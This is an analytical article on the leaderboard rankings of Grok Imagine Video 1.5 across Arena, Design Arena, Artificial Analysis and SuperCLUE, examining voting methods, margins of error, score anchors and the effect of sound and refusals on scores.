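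### When votes aren't independent

The usual intervals also assume that every vote is independent. Ten votes from someone who always prefers saturated colours contain less information than ten votes from ten people. The same is true of repeated votes on one pair of videos, which Arena's video boards originally allowed. *CoArena* (2026), an arena for AI agents, groups votes by judge when it calculates its intervals, and publishes no interval if it has too few judges. Artificial Analysis treats each vote as independent and acknowledges that its intervals "may be slightly narrow" as a result.

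*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that correlation between votes on the same prompt made practically no difference in Arena's data, and that the main obstacle was small margins between models. But users in that data rarely repeated a prompt. Artificial Analysis draws its matchups from a fixed set, currently 1,000 prompts for image-to-video with sound and 500 without, so the finding may not apply there.

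A weak correlation between one person's votes can matter if each person votes often. Suppose every evaluator casts 100 votes, and the correlation between any two votes from the same evaluator is 0.01. The variance of the result then grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.01, or almost two. A published margin of ±11 should then be about ±16, and two models that each have that published margin would have to be 22 points apart, not 16, for a direct test to separate them.

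## Open public votes: Arena and Design Arena

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 ranked first on two public voting sites, Arena and Design Arena, in early June 2026. On Arena, it had dropped to eighth by the autumn and to eleventh of 51 models by 1 December, mostly because stronger models joined the leaderboard, though its score also fell by 20 points. Its last known Design Arena score is from 8 June.

### How Arena collects votes

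Anyone with an Arena account can vote on videos. Arena's *FAQ* describes the participants as a global mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and mentions no screening.

According to a help article from March (Arena, 2026), a voter uploads one image and writes a prompt, and the site sends both to two models without revealing which ones. The clips can take up to ten minutes to arrive and typically last 5 to 8 seconds. The voter has to view both before choosing. Arena reveals the models' names right after the vote and counts only votes cast while the names were hidden.

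Voters are therefore judging videos they asked for. Someone who uploads a photo of their dog can tell whether the dog in the clip still looks like theirs, which a stranger can't. But nobody controls the mix of images and prompts, so scores can change when different people start using the site.

In March, Arena allowed each user two generations a day. The image-to-video board gained about 8,100 votes a day between 6 March and 1 December. If the limit stayed in place, at least 4,000 people must have voted on an average day, so no single voter can have had much influence on the rankings.

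Arena also discards some votes. According to its changelog, in September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it started removing duplicate votes from the video boards and became more consistent about dropping votes where a model's identity had leaked.

### The move from Discord to the web

Until January 2026, people used Video Arena through a bot on the chat service Discord. Other members of the server could see a user's prompt and the resulting videos, and vote on the videos too. Arena kept a separate "Author Vote" category for votes by the people who wrote the prompts.

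The web version opened with 15 models. From 21 January, the leaderboards combined votes from both places. On 10 March, Arena dropped the author category because only the author of a prompt can vote on the website.

Arena told users to expect some movement in the scores because it would add more languages and more kinds of prompt. Its boards from 12 December 2025 and 10 February 2026 omit model names, but most entries can be matched by developer and vote count. The scores of those entries seem to have changed little, by about a dozen points at most. The number of votes rose from 225,319 to 396,333 in those two months and reached 2.7 million by December 2026.

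Version 1.5 came out after the move from Discord, so its votes should all come from people judging their own requests. Older models' scores still include Discord votes. Pika 2.2, in last place, had 9,485 votes in December 2025 and still had 8,635 in the autumn of 2026.

### Which models meet, and when a score is preliminary

Arena calls each comparison a battle. Its policy as of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least one publicly available model in every battle and only public models in at least 20% of battles. Arena typically selects public models with equal probability, but it can favour new and leading ones. It reweights votes, which is meant to correct for the uneven matchups.

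Some models appear in far more battles than others. By the autumn, xAI's earlier model had 554,050 image-to-video votes, about four times as many as version 1.5. By a rough count, the earlier model took part in more than a third of all battles between March and the autumn.

A model needs at least 1,000 votes to get onto the leaderboard, and usually more, because Arena waits until the rating has stabilised. The model must also be publicly available, although a company can arrange an early listing if it commits to a release within two weeks.

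Companies can also test unreleased models under code names, including several variants of the same model, and Arena gives them the results privately. If the company releases the model, its score is preliminary until enough new votes come in after the release. The policy doesn't specify how many. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, which copied Arena's text-to-video board, lists xAI's earlier model in sixth place with a score of 1,357 ±10. That score was still marked preliminary after 16,110 votes.

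### Sound

Arena ranks image-to-video models on a single board, whether or not they produce audio. The site picks each pair at random, so a voter may have to compare a clip that has dialogue with a silent one.

Arena lists Google's Veo 3 once with audio and once without, which gives an idea of how much sound matters to these voters. The autumn board doesn't name its models, but their order matches the named December board, which suggests that Veo 3 had 1,331 points with audio and 1,258 without, and that Veo 3 Fast had 1,326 and 1,257. With a gap of about 70 points, voters would choose the version with sound roughly 60% of the time, assuming the two versions don't differ in other ways.

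Version 1.5 generates sound, which presumably helps it against older, silent models. It has no such advantage over Seedance 2.0 or most other recent rivals, which also generate sound.

### The record on Arena

| Date | First place | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | xAI's earlier model (720p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | A Google model, 1,402 ±16 | – | – |
| 10 February 2026 | xAI's earlier model | – | 1st, 1,402 ±9, 13,668 votes |
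| 6 March | xAI's earlier model | – | 1st, 1,404 ±6, 66,616 votes |
| Early April | Seedance 2.0, 1,449 ±11 | – | Unknown |
| Around 31 May | Version 1.5 | 1st, 1,473, about 5,500 votes | 1,421 (inferred from the reported gain) |
| Undated, between 14 September and 30 October | MiniMax H3, 1,495 ±5 (inferred) | 8th, 1,456 ±4, 137,459 votes (inferred) | 12th, 1,415 ±4, 554,050 votes (inferred) |
| 1 December | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 1,510 | 11th, 1,453 | 15th, 1,410 |

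The earlier model ranked first, but it was nearly tied with the runner-up. Arena listed its 480p version on 28 January and its 720p version on 4 February. Six days later, the 720p version led a Google model by one point. Aigazine, an AI news site, then reported a score of 1,406 ±7 from more than 49,000 votes. On 6 March, the lead over Google was two points, and the Google model's margin of error was ±12. Arena gave the xAI model a rank spread of first to third.

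Seedance 2.0's lead in April was more convincing. Its score of 1,449 was 45 points higher than the score that had put xAI first a month earlier.

Version 1.5 put xAI back in first place. Arena announced that the preview scored 52 points above its predecessor and also ranked ahead of Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse, according to a copy of the announcement on traeai, a site that summarises posts about AI. Seedance 2.0 reportedly had 1,467 points, 6 fewer than version 1.5.

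The copied text of the announcement gives neither a vote count nor a margin of error. The only count, more than 5,500 votes, comes from an AI directory's page on xAI's model, which is a weak source. On the autumn board, an entry with 3,734 votes had a margin of ±11 and one with 6,488 had ±8, so version 1.5's margin at its debut was probably about ±9. A margin of that size is small enough to establish that version 1.5 beat its predecessor, but its 6-point lead over Seedance 2.0 was too small to show which model voters preferred.

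The debut score may also have been preliminary. xAI's earlier model received about 2,200 votes a day in February. At that pace, 5,500 votes would take two or three days. If Arena published the score on the day the preview came out, it must have gathered at least some of the votes beforehand, under a code name.

### Identifying the autumn entry

Arena's autumn board in the table lists developers but not models. The eighth-place entry, with 1,456 ±4 points, belongs to SpaceXAI, xAI's new name. It is almost certainly version 1.5, because SpaceXAI's other two entries fit the earlier model. One has 1,385 points from 19,429 votes, close to the 19,518 votes that the earlier model's 480p version had in March. The other has 554,050 votes, which fits the 720p version.

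The board is undated, but it includes a HiDream model that Arena added on 14 September, and someone had stored a copy by 30 October. The second half of September seems most likely, because Wan 3.0 joined on 2 September and the Alibaba entry that fits it had only 3,442 votes. That entry was in third place, and IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on Arena's rankings, noted on 7 September that Wan 3.0 had just entered the video ranking in the top three.

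Version 1.5's rank spread on this board was sixth to ninth, so at least five models were ahead of it even after allowing for the margins of error.

By 1 December, Grok Imagine Video 1.5 had an Arena score of 1,453, four points behind HiDream's model and two ahead of FLUX 3, which are gaps too small to mean much. It trailed Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash by 57 points, which means voters would still prefer the Grok clip about 42% of the time. Arena also marks the models with the best score for their cost. xAI's earlier model is among them, but version 1.5 isn't, because Omni 1.2 Flash scores higher and costs less per video.

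### When version 1.5 lost first place

Version 1.5 probably lost first place by 3 August, when Arena added MiniMax's H3. H3's score in the autumn was 1,495 ±5, which is 22 points higher than version 1.5's score at its debut. Unless H3 started with a much lower score, it overtook version 1.5 immediately.

Seedance 2.0 may have taken the lead first, at some point in June or July, but the published reports don't show whether it did. It was only 6 points behind at the end of May and 19 points ahead by the autumn.

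traeai's *Grok Imagine Video* (2026) includes Arena's announcement that Wan 2.7 had entered the image-to-video board in fifth place with 1,434 points. Arena's changelog dates the entry to 23 June. Four models on the autumn board had been released by June and score higher than Wan 2.7: Seedance 2.0, Gemini Omni Flash, version 1.5 and HappyHorse 1.0. These were probably the top four when Wan 2.7 entered, but the announcement doesn't give their order.

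Arena publishes the full history of its leaderboards, including image-to-video, as a dataset with the date of every update. The dataset should show how Grok Imagine Video 1.5 ranked.

### New rivals and a lower score

Ten models ranked above version 1.5 on 1 December. Only one of them, Seedance 2.0, was clearly on the leaderboard when version 1.5 debuted.

| Model | Joined Arena's image-to-video board | Score on 1 December |
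|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November | 1,510 |
| Kling 4.0 | November | 1,498 |
| MiniMax H3 | 3 August | 1,495 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 17 August | 1,495 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 27 August | 1,488 |
| Wan 3.0 | 2 September | 1,483 |
| Seedance 2.0 | By early April | 1,479 |
| SkyReels V4 | After the autumn board | 1,477 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Probably June | 1,466 |
| HiDream-O1-Video-1.0 | September | 1,457 |

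New models caused most of version 1.5's drop to eleventh place in December. If it had kept its 1,473 points, it would have been ninth. If its score had fallen but no new models had arrived, it would have been second, behind Seedance 2.0.

Version 1.5's score fell from 1,473 to 1,456 by the autumn and lost only three more points by December. If the debut margin was about ±9, chance alone would rarely produce a 17-point drop, so the decline still needs an explanation.

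A shift in the whole scale doesn't explain version 1.5's drop either. The 480p version of xAI's earlier model has gained no votes since February, yet its score rose from 1,380 to 1,385 by the autumn. Other models that were no longer gaining votes also rose slightly, including Runway's, from 1,047 to 1,052. The scale therefore seems to have drifted up by a few points over those months.

The size of the fall depends on the comparison. Version 1.5's lead over its predecessor shrank from 52 points to 43, which could be mostly chance. Against Seedance 2.0, it went from 6 points ahead to 26 behind. By the formula, that is a modest drop in the Grok clip's share of votes, from about 51% at the debut to about 46% in December.

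The score may have fallen because the opponents changed. The early votes came from battles with models available in May, and Arena can pick new models more often than old ones. If version 1.5 does worse against the newest models than its score predicts, each new model lowers the score slightly. The mix of voters and images may also have changed over the summer. xAI could also have changed the model on its own servers, but the 1080p option it added in August is unlikely to be the reason, because Arena still lists the model at 720p.

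### Other Arena boards

xAI's earlier model also did well outside image-to-video. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that it was fourth in text-to-video on Arena at launch, and by March it was sixth. When Arena opened a board for video editing that month, the model took first place there, ahead of Kling o3 Pro, according to Vo3 AI's *2026's Top 2 AI Video Models Revealed*, a post on a video company's blog.

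Version 1.5 has much less of a record on these boards. Arena's changelog lists only the "agent" entry in text-to-video.

### How Design Arena works

Design Arena covers creative work, including websites, logos, slides and video. *Design Arena as Data Engine*, an analysis by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes the voting as part of making something. People come with a request, compare the models' responses, and leave with a design they can use. Like Arena's voters, they judge responses to their own requests, though they probably include more people interested in design.

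Design Arena also uses pairwise votes and a Bradley–Terry fit. According to its changelog, it switched to that method on 7 October 2025 after finding an "oversight" in its Elo system. The changelog lists a starting strength of 1.0 for every model. The software then adjusts the strengths until they change by less than 0.0001, or up to 200 times. For a model of average strength, a change that small is about 0.02 points, so stopping there should make almost no difference to the ranking.

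The settings don't specify an anchor model, so a score of 1,350 in the winter may not be comparable to 1,350 in June, especially since the list of models keeps changing.

Design Arena has separate boards for video, image-to-video and video editing. It launched the editing board in October 2025 with four models. These models work from an existing clip instead of an image or a text prompt.

### The Grok models on Design Arena

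xAI's earlier model reached first place on all three boards. The evidence comes from a series of undated Aigazine articles, at least one of which relies on a post by an analyst called XFreeze.

- On the video board, the model entered in first place with 1,351 points, according to Aigazine. Other articles give it 1,327 and 1,337, still in first place, and the higher of these two scores put it about 33 points ahead of the next model.
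- In image-to-video, it led with 1,354 points, ahead of Google's Veo 3.1.
- In video editing, its 480p version was third with 1,253 points. Another article has the model first with 1,281.

The Grok model ranked third in video editing despite having the highest win rate on the board. Aigazine reports that it won 66% of its votes but was three points behind the second-place model. It had probably faced weaker opponents.

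Version 1.5 ranked first in image-to-video with 1,357 points, according to the @grok post of 8 June that Blockchain.News relayed. The report gives no vote count or margin of error, but about a thousand votes for each model would be enough to confirm a 49-point lead over Seedance 2.0.

The 49-point lead may not have been over second place, because the post compares version 1.5 with only two ByteDance models. xAI's earlier model had reached 1,354 on the same board. If it was still listed with a score near that, it would have been second, only a few points behind version 1.5. Design Arena may have removed it by then, or its score may have fallen as stronger models joined.

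For the same reason, the scores of 1,354 and 1,357 don't show that version 1.5 was only three points better than its predecessor. They come from different dates and possibly different groups of competitors. The 52-point gain on Arena is the better measure of the improvement because both models were on that board at the same time.

No Design Arena score dated after 8 June was found for version 1.5. At least six of the models that now rank above it on Arena came out after that date, including H3, Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0. If Design Arena has added them, version 1.5 has probably lost first place there too.

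## Votes by selected evaluators: Artificial Analysis

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 ranked second on Artificial Analysis's image-to-video board with sound in June 2026, fourth in August and ninth in late October. Its score fell from 1,111 in August to 1,067 in October, but Artificial Analysis had changed the anchor for its scores between those dates. The model fell in the ranking because stronger models joined the board, and it did no worse overall against the rivals that stayed.

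Unlike Arena and Design Arena, Artificial Analysis picks its voters, writes the prompts and supplies the images. This gives it much more control over what the votes measure, but the voters judge clips they didn't request.

### The evaluators

Artificial Analysis calls its voters "validated private evaluators" and says it screens and verifies each one before they see a matchup. It describes them as a large pool but doesn't say how many there are, where they live or whether any make videos for a living. On the text-to-video boards, about one matchup in five is a test with an answer that nearly everyone agrees on. If an evaluator fails these tests, the company throws out all their votes from that session. It doesn't mention the tests in its account of image-to-video, though the same people probably vote on both. "Validated" seems to mean that evaluators pay attention and agree with the majority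 on easy cases, not that they are experts.

Evaluators see the starting image beside the prompt. Both clips play at full size in a single player, and evaluators can switch between them. They can't vote until each clip has played for eight seconds. On the leaderboard with sound, Artificial Analysis wants evaluators to wear headphones and judge the sound too. It sets all clips to about the same loudness so that no model wins by being louder.

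The player also shows short hints about what the prompt is meant to test. For a prompt about dialogue, the hint might be to watch the speaker's lips. The hints probably make the votes more informative about that skill, but less like an ordinary viewer's choice.

### Prompts and images

Each image-to-video prompt pairs an image with a text written for it. Artificial Analysis tags every prompt with one of ten use cases, such as advertising or architecture, and one of ten capabilities, such as physics or camera control. On the board with sound, it picks a combination of use case and capability, with equal odds for each, and then a random prompt from that combination. A walkthrough of a house therefore counts as much as a selfie, although people probably animate selfies far more often. Two of the ten capabilities concern sound, so roughly a fifth of the matchups on that board should mainly test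 sound. On the silent board, Artificial Analysis picks prompts at random from the whole set.

Artificial Analysis says the best models handle simple requests well, so it uses difficult prompts, such as those that call for large movements or several interacting subjects. It also stops using a prompt once the votes no longer separate the models. Both practices tend to widen the gaps between scores, so a 50-point lead here may correspond to a smaller difference on the requests most people make.

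Each model generates ten-second widescreen clips, with a fixed random seed if the model accepts one. This suggests that each model makes only one clip per prompt, though Artificial Analysis doesn't say so. If so, an unlucky clip would count against the model every time that prompt comes up, whereas on Arena each battle produces new clips. Votes on the same prompt would then be correlated, making the true margins of error wider than the published ones.

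Artificial Analysis described this procedure on 3 December for v2.1 of the boards. The known scores for Grok Imagine Video 1.5 come from earlier versions, which used older prompts and may have had somewhat different rules.

### Two boards, refitted every hour

Because the two boards are separate, evaluators never compare a silent clip with one that has audio. Artificial Analysis recalculates the scores every hour. On the board with sound, version 1.5's score differs by only one point between two copies from 24 August, with 1,111 points from 5,840 samples in one and 1,110 from 5,890 in the other.

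Artificial Analysis shows clips at up to 1080p and never upscales them, so a 720p clip probably looks softer than a 1080p one when both play at full size. Version 1.5 couldn't generate 1080p video until August, which may have lost it votes against Veo 3.1 or the Pro version of Kling 3.0. Resolution doesn't explain the gap to Seedance 2.0, because Artificial Analysis listed that model at 720p too.

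### The move away from public votes

Artificial Analysis used to count votes from the public. Its *State of AI Q2 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) mentioned "millions of votes in our crowd-sourced arenas". In October 2025, a Kling press release distributed by Get News (2025) described the video leaderboard as a ranking "via public voting".

The leaderboards still credited "blind user votes" on 24 August 2026. By 26 October, Artificial Analysis had changed the description to state that the ratings with sound used only votes from private evaluators, while the silent ratings also included public votes cast before 1 January 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons*, a page from late November, also credits private evaluators for the scores.

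The company doesn't explain the January cutoff. The simplest explanation is that it switched to private evaluators around the New Year, kept the existing public votes on the silent board, and took months to update the wording on its site. Public votes may also have still counted in August, with the company later removing those cast in 2026. If the first explanation is right, only private evaluators' votes counted for Grok Imagine Video 1.5, since the model came out in May. If the second is right, its August scores include some public votes. In either case, its October score with sound includes none.

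By 3 December, Artificial Analysis said that public votes didn't count toward any of its video benchmarks, though visitors can still vote in its public Video Arena. The October page seems to contradict this because it describes an earlier version of the silent board, v1.0. The December rules are for v2.1, which has a new set of prompts, so votes on the old prompts probably couldn't carry over.

Artificial Analysis gives no reason for the change, but it would be hard to make anonymous visitors wear headphones or to check one in five of their answers.

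### The record

| Date | Board | First place | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | xAI's earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of the earlier model, January 2026 | Silent (inferred) | xAI's earlier model | – | 1st |
| 6 April | Silent (inferred) | Seedance 2.0, 1,356 | – | 3rd, 1,333 |
| 22 June | With sound | Seedance 2.0, 1,194 | 2nd, 1,113 | Unknown |
| 24 August | With sound | Seedance 2.0, 1,191 | 4th, 1,111 ±8 | 11th, 1,076 ±6 |
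| 24 August | Silent | Gemini Omni Flash, 1,365 | 4th, 1,328 | 5th, 1,325 |
| 26 October | With sound, v1.1 | MiniMax H3, 1,140 | 9th, 1,067 ±17 | No longer listed |
| 26 October | Silent, v1.0 | Gemini Omni Flash, 1,368 | Unknown | Unknown |

Version 1.5 entered the leaderboard for video with sound in second place. RCTV (2026) listed it there by 8 June, behind Seedance 2.0, and it held the same rank on 22 June. Wan 2.7 was third on that date, 21 points behind, with only 2,310 samples. The gap was probably larger than sampling error would explain, but not by much.

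The scores of June's top two models barely changed over the summer. Seedance 2.0 led version 1.5 by 81 points in June and 80 in August. Version 1.5 dropped to fourth because Gemini Omni Flash and MiniMax's H3 joined the board above it. In August, it was 71 points behind Omni Flash in third place and about level with HappyHorse 1.1, which had 1,106 points. Artificial Analysis gave version 1.5 a range of fourth to fifth.

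Version 1.5 dropped from fourth to ninth for the same reason. Of the eight models ahead of it in October, Seedance 2.0 and H3 had already been ahead in August, and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 had replaced the original Omni Flash. The other five (FLUX 3, FLUX 3 Max, Seedance 2.5, Wan 3.0 and H3 Max) were new to the board. No model that ranked below version 1.5 in August had overtaken it by October.

The top seven models in October were very close. Artificial Analysis gave H3 a rank range of first to sixth, and only 19 points separated it from Seedance 2.0 in seventh place. Version 1.5 was 73 points behind H3, with a range of ninth to tenth. That gap means evaluators would choose the Grok clip over H3's about 40% of the time.

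The model's latest known rank here is from October, when Artificial Analysis said v2.1 of the image-to-video boards was "coming soon", with new prompts, more models and 1080p video on the silent board. It had moved text-to-video to v2.1 by 25 November, the date of *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. Version 1.5 may do a little better on the new silent board now that it can generate 1080p video, but many of its rivals can also generate video at that resolution.

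### Why 1,111 became 1,067

In August, Artificial Analysis anchored its scores by setting Seedance 1.5 Pro, an older ByteDance model, at 1,000. By October, that model had left the board and the anchor was the Pro version of Kling 3.0. The difference between Grok's August and October scores is therefore meaningless.

Kling 3.0 Pro was on both boards, which allows a rough conversion. In August it had 1,072 points, 39 fewer than version 1.5. If Kling had been the anchor then, at 1,000 points, version 1.5 would have scored 1,039. On that scale, the apparent 44-point fall becomes a 28-point rise.

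However, this conversion depends only on Kling, which seems to have done worse. Kling was level with Veo 3.1 Fast in August and 17 points behind it in October. Because Kling is the anchor, a drop in its results raises every other converted score. It is fairer to compare version 1.5 with all the rivals that both boards list by name.

| Rival | Version 1.5's lead, 24 August | Version 1.5's lead, 26 October | Change |
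|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | −80 | −54 | +26 |
| MiniMax H3 | −73 | −73 | 0 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | +5 | +6 | +1 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | +27 | +25 | −2 |
| Veo 3.1 | +27 | +39 | +12 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | +38 | +50 | +12 |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | +39 | +67 | +28 |
| PixVerse V6 | +46 | +43 | −3 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | +51 | +51 | 0 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni Pro | +51 | +63 | +12 |
| Vidu Q3 Turbo | +72 | +100 | +28 |

Version 1.5 gained about 10 points on these rivals on average, and at worst it lost three points to one of them. The margins of error on its own two scores, ±8 and ±17, combine to about ±19, so a 10-point gain could easily be chance and isn't good evidence that the model improved.

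The two boards also use different sets of votes. Version 1.5's samples fell from 5,890 to 3,463, and Seedance 2.0's from 15,202 to 2,799, so Artificial Analysis must have discarded votes. Fourteen of the 31 models on the August board were no longer listed by October, and votes from comparisons with them may have been discarded too. On its text-to-video boards, Artificial Analysis counts only votes between currently listed models, and it stops counting votes on a model's earlier clips when the model moves to a new host.

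Some of the clips were probably new as well. In October, the names of H3 and FLUX 3 Max included their resolutions, 768p and 720p. Version 1.5's name didn't include a resolution, but its listed price was for 1080p. If the evaluators were by then watching 1080p Grok clips, the sharper picture may explain part of the small gain, though Seedance 2.0 had probably switched to 1080p too.

Fewer samples explain only part of the increase in the margin from ±8 to ±17. On their own, they would have raised it to about ±10. In October, Artificial Analysis introduced a statistical method on its editing boards that includes the uncertainty in every other model's rating, and it uses the same method for text-to-video. This method probably widened the image-to-video intervals too. If so, the October margin is the more accurate of the two.

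### The earlier model's first places

xAI's earlier model did what version 1.5 hasn't been shown to do here and reached first place. At its launch in January 2026, Grok Imagine 1.0 led both the text-to-video and the image-to-video rankings, ahead of Runway Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Veo 3.1, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*.

These were almost certainly the silent boards. The same article describes Kling 2.5 Turbo as a model without audio, so it couldn't have appeared on a board with sound. Basenor also reported an image-to-video score of 1,329 for the Grok model, which fits the range of scores on the silent boards.

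The model then fell on the silent image-to-video leaderboard from third in April, as listed by Magic Hour, to fifth in August, though its score dropped by only eight points. New competitors overtook it, and later its successor.

DeepLearning.AI, the education company Andrew Ng founded, published the article on the launch and disclosed in it that Ng has a personal investment in Artificial Analysis. An investor gains if people treat the company's rankings as authoritative, and DeepLearning.AI calls the leaderboard "an independent quality ranking". But there is no sign that the investment affected the Grok model's position, and the scores from other sources are consistent with first place.

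Artificial Analysis says it accepts no compensation from providers for listing a model or for a favourable result. It also says its "ongoing work with leading model labs" informed the list of capabilities it tests. The companies being ranked therefore have some influence on what the test covers, though they presumably want different things from it.

### With sound and without

Version 1.5 ranked fourth on both boards in August. It was far behind the leaders and well ahead of its predecessor on the board with sound, but close to both on the board without sound.

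| Rival | Version 1.5's lead with sound | Version 1.5's lead without sound |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | −80 | −9 |
| MiniMax H3 | −73 | −18 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | −71 | −37 |
| xAI's earlier model | +35 | +3 |

By these scores, evaluators would choose Seedance 2.0 over version 1.5 about 61% of the time when they can hear the clips and 51% when they can't. The likely reason is that the Grok model's picture is nearly as good as Seedance's but its sound is noticeably worse.

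Gaps might also shrink on a leaderboard without audio because evaluators have less to judge. That can't fully explain the difference between the leaderboards, since the order of the leaders changes too. Omni Flash was nine points behind Seedance 2.0 with sound and 28 points ahead without sound. Seedance seems to gain a lot from its audio, more than Omni Flash or either Grok model does.

The earlier model had the same weakness at text-to-video. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth without sound, 40 points behind Seedance 2.0, and eleventh with sound, 133 points behind. Since the pattern appears in both tasks, it probably reflects the model's audio rather than the image-to-video prompts.

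Version 1.5 reduced that weakness but didn't remove it. It leads the old model by 35 points on the leaderboard with sound, which fits xAI's claim of better speech. xAI also claimed more believable motion and physics, but the leaderboard without sound offers almost no support for this. Version 1.5 leads by only three points there, which means evaluators would choose it over the old model 50.4% of the time.

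The motion may still have improved, since evaluators vote on the whole clip and better movement could have come with another change that they liked less. The silent board also uses different prompts from the board with sound, and Artificial Analysis's summary gives no margins of error for the silent scores. The public votes from before 2026 matter less, because all five models in this comparison came out later. Those votes could only have affected them indirectly, through the scores of older opponents.

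Sound may also partly explain why version 1.5 did better on Arena. Its known scores there are all within 26 points of Seedance 2.0's, much closer than on Artificial Analysis's board with sound. Arena's published instructions don't require headphones, and someone who watches two clips with the volume off judges only the picture, as on a board without sound.

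## Scored tests: SuperCLUE and research benchmarks

Votes show which clip people preferred but not why, so the idea that sound is Grok Imagine Video 1.5's weak point is a guess based on the gap between two leaderboards. A scored test can check such guesses directly because every model gets the same tasks and a person or an AI model grades each clip against written criteria. The only scored ranking known to include version 1.5 is from SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, which gave it 65.79 points in October 2026, the fourth-highest of six reported totals.

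### How a clip gets a score

*From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) includes the instructions for an AI judge that grades image-to-video clips. The judge first rates picture quality, ignoring whether the clip follows the prompt. It then looks for objects or scenes that change when they shouldn't. For some tasks it also checks whether the clip obeys an unstated rule and shows the expected process. It must strongly penalise severe failures even when they are brief. Voters have no such rule and may forgive a brief error, such as a hand that has six fingers for half a second.

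Some tests are more like puzzles. *VGI-Bench*, by He, Wei and colleagues, has 27 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty with ten image-prompt pairs per level, for 810 pairs in all. The image is the first frame of the video. The benchmark requires a valid process as well as a plausible final state, so a clip that ends with a solved puzzle shouldn't pass if the pieces jumped into place.

Older benchmarks mostly use formulas instead of a judge, and Han, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Video-Bench* that such formulas often match human judgement poorly. One reason is low resolution. According to Inbasekar and colleagues, the tools in VBench, a widely used benchmark, shrink each frame to 224 × 224 pixels, which hides small faults. VBench's successor has an AI model answer yes-or-no questions, and the model tends to judge the physics correct unless the failure is catastrophic.

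Cost is another problem. A full VBench run takes 6,230 videos per model, which would cost about $7,000 at Arena's median of $1.12 for a version 1.5 clip. That may be one reason academic benchmarks often test only a few commercial models.

### SuperCLUE's table of 23 October

SuperCLUE started as a test of language models in Chinese. *SuperCLUE* (2023) describes a benchmark with three parts, one of which used users' queries and ratings from a site where models competed. SuperCLUE now also has an image-to-video table, and the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported the 23 October update in *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026).

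| Model | Total | Place among Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 71.46 | 1st |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 67.38 | Reference only |
| Wan 3.0 | 66.63 | 2nd |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 65.79 | Reference only |
| Seedance 2.5 | 64.63 | Joint 3rd |
| Kling V3 Pro | 64.06 | Joint 3rd |
| PixVerse V6 and Vidu Q3 Pro | – | Joint 4th |

SuperCLUE includes foreign models for comparison but doesn't officially rank them. It treats totals within one point of each other as ties. Version 1.5 ties with Wan 3.0, which ties with Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, but version 1.5 is 1.59 points behind Gemini, too far for a tie. An exact rank for version 1.5 would therefore mean little, though it did clearly worse than H3.

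The one-point rule may also treat some chance differences as real. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and a model's score typically varies by 20 points from task to task. The standard error of its average is then about 1.4 points. Giving every model the same tasks cancels some of that noise, but version 1.5's 1.16-point lead over Seedance 2.5 could still be luck.

Each total combines a score for basic ability with one for application, and for H3 and Wan 3.0 it is the plain average of the two. H3 scored 67.10 for basic ability and 75.82 for application, while Wan 3.0 scored 68.51 and 64.75. Wan 3.0 is slightly better at the basics, but H3 is 11 points ahead in application and would still lead overall if application counted for only an eighth of the total. 快科技 gives no such breakdown for version 1.5.

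It also doesn't explain what the tasks were, how many there were or who graded the clips. HKU Business School's *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released* says that SuperCLUE and Artificial Analysis rely mainly on algorithms, AI judges or arenas, but it is about image generation. It seems likely that an AI judge scored the video table too, though this is weak evidence.

### When a model doesn't deliver

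SuperCLUE gives a model zero for any task on which it can't produce a video. According to 快科技, some models, such as Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and PixVerse V6, lost points this way because of restrictions on real people, limits on clip length and content moderation. Version 1.5 isn't among the examples, but it may also have missed some tasks.

A few zeros can change the order. If Seedance 2.5 failed to deliver on 2% of the tasks, its average on the rest was about 65.95, slightly higher than version 1.5's total. If it failed on 10%, that average was about 71.8, higher than H3's total. 快科技 doesn't report the actual share of failed tasks. Restrictions on real people would matter a lot in image-to-video, where many users start from a portrait. ByteDance's app already blocked real faces in starting images for Seedance 2.0.

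On voted leaderboards, a refusal affects a model's score only if the operator counts it as a loss, because each vote needs two clips and a refusal may leave nothing to vote on. Seedance 2.5 ranks above version 1.5 on those boards, and the zeros could plausibly explain why SuperCLUE has the opposite order. The zeros matter for animating family photos but mostly not for animating drawings.

*VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. It tested nine AI agents that make videos by writing code, without a video-generation model, and gave each agent an hour per task. AI judges graded the finished videos, and people compared them in blind pairs. The table below ranks the agents by the AI judges' quality scores, first on delivered videos only and then with each missing video counted as zero.

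| Agent's model | Videos delivered, of 239 | Judges, delivered only | Judges, missing = 0 | Human votes, delivered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 239 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 232 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 184 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 236 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 213 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 179 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
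| GPT-5.6 Sol | 213 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 193 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

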